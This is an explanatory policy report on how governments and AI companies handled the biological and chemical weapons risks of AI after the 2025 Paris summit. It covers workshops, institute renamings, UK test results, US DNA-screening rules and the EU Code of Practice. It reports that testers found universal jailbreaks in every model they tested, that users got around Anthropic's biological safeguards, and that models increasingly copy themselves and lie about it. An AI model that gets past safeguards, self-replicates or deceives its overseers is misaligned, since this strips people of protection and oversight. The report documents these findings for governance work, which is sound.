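NTI and RAND called their workshop "AI Safety Institutes and AIxBio Governance". "AIxBio" is shorthand for the point where AI meets the life sciences. About 25 experts from government, industry and research took part, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. Jaime Yassif of NTI chaired it with Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center. NTI listed three goals:

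- Develop a shared framework for understanding the thresholds at which AI presents unacceptable biological risks.
- Draw up a research agenda on technical safeguards against misuse.
- Find ways for AI safety institutes to work together and share resources on the subject.

Participants answered questionnaires beforehand, and the workshop held a separate session on each goal. In the session on the first goal, participants stressed that technical experts needed to agree on "red lines", capabilities that would make the biological risk unacceptable, and that policymakers would have to back them. NTI did not report any agreement on what those red lines should be. Getting policymakers' backing may well be harder than getting experts to agree, because experts can measure what a model is able to do, but how much risk a country should accept is a political decision, and the politicians were not at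 the workshop.

*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, September 2025) gives more detail. Workshop participants favoured "if–then" thresholds, which tie a specific, measurable trigger to a response chosen in advance. For instance, if a model passes a certain test, its developer must restrict who can use it. The advantage is that nobody has to calculate the total risk of an attack first, which may be impossible. Companies had already built similar frameworks, but each had picked its own triggers. Participants wanted international standards, including unified safety frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient definition of danger.

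The participants also wanted better tests, covering specialised tools as well as general chatbots. They proposed safe "proxy" environments in which researchers can study a step towards misuse without doing anything dangerous. They called for AI developers and biosecurity experts to share information in ways that protect privacy. To start this work, they suggested flexible "coalitions of the willing" and contact points in organisations such as the World Health Organization.

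A coalition of willing countries was a realistic idea, given that two governments refused that day to sign even a vague statement. Its weakness is that an attacker can use a model from a country that has not joined. The participants came from "advanced industrial economies", so they could hardly represent most of the countries France had invited. The United States may also have had few technical staff there, since Reuters had reported that the administration cancelled its safety institute's trip.

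The workshop's clearest legacy is a network of people. Participants discussed bringing the safety institutes into the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI had set up in 2024. In July 2025, more than 35 experts issued a statement through the forum, urging governments, companies, scientists and funders to act on biological risks from AI. The signatories listed by NTI (2025) include Steph Guerra, formerly of the White House science office, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. In *A Call to Action*, NTI describes its plan for an event on the statement in Geneva, alongside a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. The forum predates the Paris summit, so the statement can't be credited to the workshop. But NTI was still working on the subject five months later, and had found a diplomatic meeting focused on biological weapons.

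The second biosecurity session, *Realizing the Transformative Power of AI in the Life Sciences: Priorities for Safety & Security* (ENS-PSL, 2025), took place from 1 to 3 p.m. at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a university in central Paris. The benefits of AI came first in the title, and safety and security appeared in the subtitle. The speakers included Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU's AI Office, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Inglesby later signed the July statement. The session seems to have left no published conclusions.

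### Thresholds at Palaiseau

Ministers in Seoul had hoped to bring proposals on thresholds to the French summit. The OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute ran the meeting that came closest to this, a two-hour session on 7 February during a scientific conference at the Institut Polytechnique in Palaiseau, outside Paris. In the OECD's announcement, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the organisers cited the ministers' hope and said they wanted to "facilitate greater international consensus".

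This side event was more closely connected to the official programme than most. Agnès Delaborde, one of the two people who introduced it, chaired a working group on safety within the summit's Trust in AI track. After the introduction, Karine Perset, head of the OECD's AI division, presented a survey of expert opinion on thresholds.

The first panel discussed whether thresholds were a good idea and drew on other industries. Véronique Rouyer came from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and Peng Wei from a university department of mechanical and aerospace engineering. These comparisons are natural because engineers in both fields decide in advance how much risk of failure they will tolerate, but they are less helpful for biological misuse. Nobody has a record of attacks planned with AI comparable to the long records of faults in reactors and aircraft, and a terrorist can change tactics to get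 around a safeguard.

The second panel was about setting thresholds in practice. Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and Maeve Ryan of Meta spoke alongside Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technical officer, and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that tests AI systems. Meta had published its framework four days earlier. Google DeepMind and Meta thus sent people to discuss thresholds in public that week, though CSIS was right that companies did not present their frameworks on the summit's main stage.

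The OECD published recordings of the session, but no proposals for governments. The agenda covered frontier AI in general and did not mention biology, though several companies' thresholds mention it. Even a detailed proposal would probably have come too late for the leaders, because the EU's member states had approved the Paris statement the evening before.

Another meeting, at the OECD's headquarters, began half an hour before the Palaiseau session ended and produced a more tangible result. The OECD used it to launch the first global framework for companies to report how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. The framework gives outsiders a common format for comparing companies, but it does not set a level of biological capability at which a company must stop.

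### How the safety report was received

The *International AI Safety Report* came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit. It found growing but inconclusive evidence that AI lowered barriers to chemical and biological weapons. The French government welcomed the report at first. In the UK government's press release, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, praised Yoshua Bengio and his team and said she wanted their work to continue in the long term. The UK government also promised in the release that the findings would inform "crucial discussions" in Paris. Two days later, in *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*, Bello (2025) still expected the report to be presented there.

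Bengio presented the report several times, but attendees described no session in which he presented it to the leaders. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on AI risk, wrote in his RUSI commentary that discussion of the report had been "relegated to a back room". In a post at the time of the summit, quoted by thezvi in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, he described the room as "a little hotel room offsite". Both descriptions are his, so they count as one source.

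Other accounts support the main point. Wildeford wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the summit had pushed the report into one of many side events and then ignored it. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that France had sidelined the report's 100 scientists while banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Both were involved in a side event on safety, so they had a stake in the subject, but the contrast between the banners and the treatment of the scientists is hard to defend.

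In *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, Alistair Knott, a computer scientist from New Zealand, describes attending a workshop on AI safety institutes where speakers called the summit "a wasted opportunity". He writes that they thought it should have given more time to the report and had companies present their safety procedures for others to criticise.

Not everyone regretted the report's absence. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report* called it "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach to safety, which favoured "tools not rules". A former Chinese ambassador to Britain reportedly summed up the 298-page report as "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The complaint about rules is misplaced, because the report summarised the science and made no recommendations, as Bengio explained at an invitation-only discussion in Paris on the evening of 11 February.

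Biology seems to have received little attention in that discussion of the report. According to van de Blankevoort (2025), in *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety*, Bengio listed malicious use among the main kinds of risk but dwelt on systems that try to copy themselves and then lie about it. The panel that followed mentioned genome editing only as an example of how governments regulate a technology with both good and bad uses. John McDermid, a safety engineer who had contributed to the report, also heard Bengio present it that week. In *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, McDermid (2025) recorded worries from the discussion about AI agents, the models' lack of self-awareness, concentrated power and cybersecurity. These are only summaries, and they may omit mentions of biological weapons. Still, presenting the report in a more prominent venue would not by itself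 have put biological weapons in front of the leaders.

### Were the companies' frameworks presented in hotels?

Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that the participating organisations had hastily arranged presentations on "emerging security threats and company safety frameworks" offsite, in hotels around Paris. Programmes and attendees' notes confirm that the presentations were offsite. The table shows where some of the relevant meetings took place.

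| Date | Subject | Organisers | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Thresholds for frontier AI | OECD, UK AI Safety Institute | Institut Polytechnique, Palaiseau |
| 11 February | Harmonising safety and security frameworks | Frontier Model Forum | École normale supérieure |
| 11 February | Making developers' safety frameworks auditable | SaferAI, OECD and others | OECD headquarters |
| 11 February | Testing AI, with lessons from other high-risk industries | Renaissance Numérique, Microsoft, Impact AI | August Debouzy, a law firm |
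| Summit week | International work on AI safety | Centre for the Governance of AI | Salons de l'Hôtel des Arts et Métiers |

Only the last venue has "hotel" in its name, and in French *hôtel* can also mean a grand town house. Some private meetings may well have taken place in ordinary hotels. The OECD's calendar lists AI Safety Connect, an invitation-only event on 9 February with a panel on safety at the leading AI companies, but not its venue.

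The meetings on frameworks were mostly about how such documents should work in general. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, wanted to compare the science behind different frameworks and begin aligning them with global standards, according to ENS-PSL's *Securing the Future of AI*. It met in the room that the biosecurity session used half an hour later. The OECD panel, described in the OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance*, identified good practices and discussed how to audit developers. The forum and the European Commission each sent a speaker, but the speaker list includes no one from an individual AI company. The meetings did useful work, but they did not provide the public questioning of each company that Knott's speakers had wanted.

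About 200 researchers, engineers and policymakers attended the Paris AI Security Forum on 9 February, according to *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025). Judging by their titles, most of the 16 sessions listed as recorded were about protecting or controlling AI systems, and one was about biology. In that session, Melissa Hopkins spoke on the difficulties of governing biological AI models. Nevo, who co-chaired the NTI and RAND workshop two days later, spoke on AI security in general.

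Ó hÉigeartaigh went too far in writing that the summit had "excised" discussion of risk. MLex listed the risks of frontier AI among the subjects for discussion on 10 February, along with cybersecurity and codes of practice. McDermid sat on a panel in the Grand Palais about trust, governance and "industry commitments". This was probably the closest the summit came to the review of company promises that France had announced, but the panel reached no firm conclusions. Of the companies he named, only Cohere had signed the Seoul commitments, and its framework is the one that leaves out biological weapons.

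### What the official label was worth

Critics often say that France "pushed" safety to the side events. That is fair for Bengio's report and the companies' frameworks, since both were due in Paris. But there is no evidence that anyone had planned to hold the NTI and RAND workshop in the main hall, and a small meeting suited its subject better.

The summit team also had to approve the workshop. A committee of the organisers reviewed each application to check that the event fitted the summit's themes, under the *Charter for the official recognition of Side-Events of the AI Action Summit*. France was therefore willing to put its logo on a meeting about biological risk, which counts against the idea that it wanted to suppress the subject.

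The logo gave an event publicity but very little influence. Organisers paid their own costs, could not expect support from the French government, and had to promote the summit and its objectives. Afterwards they had to submit a paper summarising their results, but the charter did not require anyone to respond to it or pass it on to the leaders. The charter also set official side events for 11 February, when the leaders' statement was already finished, so the statement could not have included a red line agreed that day.

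Knott asked how the content of the side events could get into the agreements that leaders sign. The organisers would have needed to hold the expert meetings weeks earlier, while officials were still drafting, and assign someone to pass them the results. Moving the sessions to the main hall would not have been enough, judging by Knott's description of the public part of the summit as a "rather cheesy media event" with low-energy panels.

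Although Ó hÉigeartaigh was angry about the hotels, he did not want the next summit to take up the subject again. He thought combining extreme risks with investment and inclusion would weaken the results on all three. He preferred separate talks between technical and security experts, starting with the British and American institutes. He expected the US government to accept a narrow focus on the most advanced models more readily than broad regulation.

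## National security bodies in Britain and the United States after Paris

The British and American AI safety institutes, the two bodies Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to start with, both lost the word "safety" from their names within four months of the summit but kept chemical and biological weapons in their remits.

### A new name for the British institute

Britain renamed its institute first. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the summit ended. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, puts the use of AI "to develop chemical and biological weapons" first among the risks the institute would concentrate on, ahead of cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

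Earlier that week, Downing Street had not said which security questions it thought the Paris statement neglected. The Munich announcement shows that ministers were willing to name chemical and biological weapons to a foreign audience, in a text that needed no other government's agreement. It does not prove that officials had these weapons in mind when they criticised the Paris statement.

The announcement also ruled out two subjects, bias and freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with them through other programmes. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) added that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". If so, the institute gave up little by excluding the two subjects. Britain had already left bias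 to other international bodies when it set the agenda for Bletchley.

Loss of control stayed in the remit. In both documents, Kyle cited Bengio's safety report on the possibility of danger from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but he gave it a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Testing models from every country matters for biology because an attacker can choose a model from anywhere.

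In the press release, the government said it planned to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, but Kyle wrote in his letter that this work was already under way. The institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory to assess models' dual-use abilities, meaning those that could be used for both medicine and weapons. The laboratory runs Porton Down, Britain's main site for research on chemical and biological defence.

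The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. The institute's one-sentence mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with no reference to weapons or security.

### What the British tests found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the most detailed official British evidence on chemistry and biology since the Paris summit. It is the institute's first public analysis of two years of testing on more than 30 models.

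The researchers wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models did much worse than the biology experts in 2022 but overtook them in early 2024. By 2025 the best models were scoring up to 60% higher than those experts, or about 61% of the marks.

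Some of the questions were about troubleshooting experiments that go wrong. These bear more directly on weapons, because governments had counted on beginners lacking this practical skill. Experts scored 44% on troubleshooting in biology, while the best models scored about 83%. By late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested could beat the experts. Models had also overtaken experts in mid-2025 at giving advice from photographs, such as one of a contaminated petri dish.

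Other AI models marked the troubleshooting answers, and the institute was still working out how to check such marking. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but marking errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Another study came closer to measuring uplift. People without a scientific background tried to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology procedure, some using frontier models and others only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model, and values from 2.8 to 7.9 fit the data reasonably well (the confidence interval). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if one in five people had succeeded with the internet alone, slightly more than half would have succeeded with a model.

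At least for the planning stage, this result contradicts the French commission's March 2024 judgement that AI offered no advantage over an online search.

A feasible plan is still a long way from a weapon. The institute scored AI-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant an essential component was missing, and it confirmed only some of them in a laboratory. It also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. This may be because more motivated people asked more questions. The institute had yet to release most of these results. In one design task, models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to put them together in the correct order.

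The institute's staff also posed as attackers and tried to get past the companies' safeguards. In every system they tested, they found a "universal jailbreak", a method that makes a model answer many kinds of forbidden request. Finding one for biological misuse took an expert about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The improvement was large but very uneven. Basic, widely known tricks still worked on some recent models, and safeguards were often weaker on subjects other than biology.

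Open models were the hardest to protect, and by outside estimates they were only four to eight months behind closed ones. The institute therefore described good safeguards on the leading models as a way to give governments time to prepare for the same abilities becoming widely available.

The institute's work includes comparing models with the thresholds in the companies' own frameworks. So British officials can measure a model's abilities, but the companies still decide what level is too dangerous. In Seoul, ministers had hoped governments would help decide this.

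### An American order about laboratories

The first major American step after Paris was Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. It does not mention AI. In the preamble, Trump blamed the Biden administration for funding dangerous research in China and elsewhere and referred to COVID-19, so his main concern was evidently a laboratory accident.

Its main link to AI misuse is the screening of DNA orders, for which Trump set the 90-day deadline. He also gave officials 120 days to replace the policy on risky research and 180 days to produce a strategy for research that receives no federal funding. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and become ineligible for new grants for up to five years.

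The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed the order's screening provisions but warned that the order threatened research that protects Americans against disease.

Officials acted on the prohibitions much faster than on the replacement rules, which took more than a year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its first notice two days after the order. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a second notice, issued on 18 June 2025, on ending or suspending dangerous gain-of-function research.

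| What Trump ordered | Deadline | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New framework for screening DNA orders | 3 August 2025 | Issued on 5 November 2026, with full effect from October 2027 |
| New policy on dangerous research | 2 September 2025 | Issued on 20 July 2026, with agencies' guidance due by mid-January 2027 |
| Strategy for research without federal funding | 1 November 2025 | In July 2026 the government still planned for a working group to explore further measures |

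For much of that time it was hard to tell what the rules were. ASPR's page on the old framework, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace it. The 16 July 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) said the service could not determine whether the government had replaced either policy. The first replacement came out four days later.

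### How the American institute became CAISI

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

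However, the detailed remit kept the weapons. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI the job of leading unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department also wanted CAISI to:

- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and serve as their main contact in government
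- assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden ways in which an adversary might control them
- develop tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies
- protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

An official who took the word "demonstrable" literally might wait for evidence that nobody can safely produce. Waiting would conflict with the precaution that Bengio had urged before Paris and that Anthropic and OpenAI took on biology in 2025. Lutnick's department seems to have used the word more loosely, since it counted biological and chemical weapons as demonstrable when scientists still disagreed about the size of the risk.

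Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The group's reading fits the text better on chemical and biological weapons, while Carvao's fits the rest of the remit, especially the task of resisting foreign regulation, which is unusual for a body that tests whether models are dangerous.

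The Commerce Department's statement lists what CAISI "will" do, so it is evidence of the administration's priorities, not of completed tests. The old institute and its British counterpart had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release in late 2024.

### The biosecurity passages of the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Vance had referred to in Paris, that July. His speech had not mentioned biological weapons, but the plan has a section headed "Invest in Biosecurity" and another on evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

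In the biosecurity section, the administration proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It wanted enforcement instead of voluntary assurances, and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. This part of the plan was closest to the May order, but this time the White House explicitly tied screening to AI.

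CAISI was to lead the tests of frontier models, working with the developers and with agencies that understand biological risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* called the inclusion of this work "critical" and noted a similar provision in the Biden administration's 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI. The two administrations' approaches to testing therefore had something in common, even though Trump had revoked Biden's executive order.

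The centre also pointed out that chatbots pose different risks from biological AI models, which scientists use for tasks such as designing proteins. A chatbot can explain a procedure to a beginner, whereas these tools are mostly useful to people who already understand the biology. A programme that tested only the best-known chatbots could therefore miss risks from the biological models.

### What Washington did in 2026

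The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bans federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. If a project might have such a result, an independent panel must review it before the government can fund it. The policy also bans funding for research in "countries of concern".

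The policy applies when scientists plan to make or modify an agent in a laboratory based on computer work. It mostly exempts the computer work itself, even if it is meant to design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. A scientist can therefore use a federal grant to design a more dangerous organism with AI, but not to make it.

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. Many computer designs would not work, and a ban broad enough to stop the dangerous ones might also stop much useful research on drugs and vaccines. The administration was also promoting AI in science through its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted. But a design is easy to copy, and whoever obtains it need not be an American grant holder.

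The White House science office promised to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both AI and biology, but the policy gives the group no power to stop anything. Agencies had 180 days to write their own guidance, and the suspension Trump ordered in May 2025 remains in force until they do.

The screening policy of 5 November 2026 is the most concrete measure of the two. Under the framework from 2024, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. From October 2027, laboratories with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how the system will work:

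1. The supplier checks who the customer is.
2. It sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, through screening software that NIST has verified.
3. The software compares the order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
4. If it finds a match, federal authorities such as the FBI receive a report.
5. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

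The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Except for limited offline use, a new machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. NIST will test suppliers and software by trying to get past their checks, and the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

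Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article. "Voluntary" is slightly misleading, because the old framework had also made screening a condition of federal funding but did not require independent checking.

Experts found several gaps. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories and companies, or synthesisers already in use. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought some key wording was vague and worried that an attacker could get around the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can alter DNA without ordering it, and also wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals. NIST must do a lot in a short time with no guarantee of extra funding.

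More private customers may be screened than the text requires, because a supplier that also serves customers the text covers might find it simplest to screen everyone. But suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker would look for those suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend screening to the whole market.

Neither policy puts duties on the companies that make chatbots. In its November update, the Congressional Research Service noted that the screening policy holds suppliers and their customers responsible, but not necessarily the developers of AI models or biological design tools. Congress had passed no broad federal law on AI. The service also cited a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said some people had got around its biological safeguards. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim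 they meant harm, but someone with worse intentions might have used similar methods.

Chemical weapons received much less attention than biological weapons. CAISI's remit includes them, but the May 2025 order and both 2026 policies deal only with biology. The main federal safeguard of 2026 would not hinder an attacker who wanted a chemical weapon, because making one does not require synthetic DNA.

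### Did it help to drop the word "safety"?

Two weeks after the Paris summit, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that the loss of the term "safety" was good for work on chemical and biological weapons risk. His essay, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025), traced the problem with the term to 2023, when prominent people warned that AI might cause human extinction. MacCarthy wrote that politicians were embarrassed to endorse such fears and afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety", a term vague enough to cover extinction as well as national security, cybersecurity and disinformation.

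According to MacCarthy, the phrase "AI safety" never lost its association with machines escaping human control. The institutes in Britain and the United States were doing useful tests on real risks, but their name made them look like "hot-beds of concern about existential risk". One of those real risks, in his view, was that AI could help non-experts with chemical or biological weapons. A body with "security" in its name could study such risks without defending predictions of human extinction.

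Events in France support part of this, since biological misuse disappeared from the programme along with loss of control, a risk Anne Bouverot had dismissed. If governments had kept the two subjects apart from the start, the organisers might have found it harder to drop both. MacCarthy also wondered whether the American institute would survive Trump's review of AI policy. It did, though it lost the word "safety" from its name, and its remit included biosecurity and chemical weapons.

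He was less convincing about Paris itself. He wanted Britain and the United States to sign the leaders' statement, but it did not mention the weapons risk that he called real and urgent. France had also dropped "safety" from the summit's name, but the weapons risk got no more attention as a result. Dropping the word seems to have helped only where officials already wanted to work on the subject.

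Britain did not separate the subjects as cleanly as MacCarthy hoped, either. The institute still tests whether models could copy themselves to other computers, and success rates on those tests rose from below 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Removing "safety" from the institute's name may have made it easier to defend politically, but its researchers continued to study loss of control. MacCarthy himself thought it would be "unfortunate" if work on bias suffered.

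The new label also has drawbacks, including secrecy. When the AI Security Institute introduced its report in December 2025, it acknowledged that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The published results do not name the models, and the institute withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks. Readers can see that basic tricks got past some companies' safeguards, but they cannot tell which companies to avoid or press for improvements.

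This secrecy predates the institute's new name. The institute had worked in much the same way since 2023, and it published its first general report ten months after the change. Some of the secrecy is necessary, because detailed test questions on biological weapons could help an attacker. That does not justify withholding the names of companies with weak safeguards, at least once the companies have had time to fix them. The institute depends on companies for access to their models, which may be a stronger reason for its discretion than national security. The American tests are supposed to be unclassified, but officials can also withhold unclassified results.

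The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* raised another problem with closer ties to defence. AI Now, an American research group critical of the technology industry, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in its own military and security services, and warned that these systems have weaknesses that could endanger national security. Kyle's letter describes the laboratory's role as helping to assess models, which is different from buying them for the armed forces. But his Munich announcement included an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models in public services, so the government was becoming a potential customer of a company whose models it tests.

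The loss of international reach is harder to answer. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union had endorsed the paragraph on these weapons. Kyle promised to share British research "with our allies" and called on "the democratic world" to rally together. Lutnick wanted CAISI to compete with adversaries' systems and resist foreign rules. Neither approach has an obvious place for China, whose companies publish some of the strongest open models, or for most of the countries France invited to Paris, many of which have no institute of their own to test models.

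In a commentary for RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet proposed two ways to sustain wider cooperation. Future summits could have separate tracks for frontier AI and AI for the public interest. If that failed, governments could set up a new forum, as they had for nuclear technology during the Cold War. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, scientists from rival states discussed civilian uses of nuclear technology, which made it easier to talk about the dangers as well. Campos and Touzet also suggested that Britain and the EU could work together on AI risk, with the British institute continuing the approach of the Bletchley summit.

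American rules may spread without any such forum. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who had spoken at the Paris AI Security Forum, expects DNA suppliers elsewhere to screen their orders so that they can sell in the American market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes this as relying on economic incentives instead of multilateral diplomacy. It could work fairly well for DNA, since foreign suppliers will have to meet the new standard to sell to federally funded American laboratories. It would do much less about AI models, because a developer abroad can publish a model's weights for anyone to download without selling anything in the United States.

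## Legal duties in the European Union and American states

The European Union, California and New York imposed duties on the companies that build chatbots, and all three named chemical and biological weapons. The US federal government's 2026 policies on DNA and laboratories put no duties on those companies. In February 2025 the European Commission endorsed the Paris statement, which left out chemical and biological weapons. Five months later it published a code of practice that puts them first in its list of risks.

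### A risk that companies must always assess

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that stems from a model's most advanced capabilities. Independent experts worked out the practical details in a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Yoshua Bengio, whose safety report had ended up at the side events in Paris, chaired one of the working groups.

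Providers have to look for many kinds of systemic risk, but they must always assess four of them:

- CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

The CBRN entry includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. It is broader than the paragraph ministers signed in Seoul because it also covers accidents and does not single out non-state actors. Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four risks to disinformation, the only risk leaders named in Paris.

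For each risk, the provider goes through the same steps before putting a model on the market:

1. It writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.
2. It tests the model. Suitable methods include studies of human uplift and harmless substitutes for classified material. The testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous answers out of the model as a likely attacker would be.
3. It estimates how probable and how severe the harm is.
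4. It compares the model with a set of risk tiers, which work like the thresholds in the companies' own frameworks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
5. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin to spare. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

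The Code's weak point is that each provider sets its own risk tiers and decides what risk is "acceptable". The Seoul commitments had the same flaw, and the Code still lacks the joint government thresholds that ministers hoped for in 2024. However, providers now have to justify their choices to a regulator. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle, as Bengio had urged before Paris.

### What providers must document

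Each provider needs a general framework and a separate Model Report for each model. It must show the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, within five working days of approving it. The Model Report is due by the day the model goes on sale, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the provider submits an interim report.

In the Model Report, the company has to explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report includes all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of questions and answers from each relevant test. Officials can use these samples to check the company's conclusion against what the model wrote, which the published frameworks seldom allow. The company normally updates the report at least every six months for its most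 capable models.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A provider can skip this if it has already assessed a model that is at least as risky, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter in biology, where few organisations have both the scientific knowledge and the security needed for the tests.

The public sees only summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and providers publish these only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Providers can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

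### Who signed the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. For signatories, the Commission promised to focus on whether they follow the Code. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

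The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Nine of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments have accepted that chapter. Many of the other signatories are small, and the chapter probably does not apply to their models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are not on the list.

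Meta declined to sign the Code, although it had published a framework with chemical and biological thresholds just before the Paris summit. Mistral signed the Code but had still not published the framework it had promised in Seoul. It may have given the AI Office a framework without publishing it, since the Code does not always require publication.

The Code also requires companies to build safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them by retraining the model, taking into account how they distribute it. This is demanding for companies that release open models, because training a model to refuse dangerous questions would probably not be enough if anyone can download it.

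### Enforcement in late 2026

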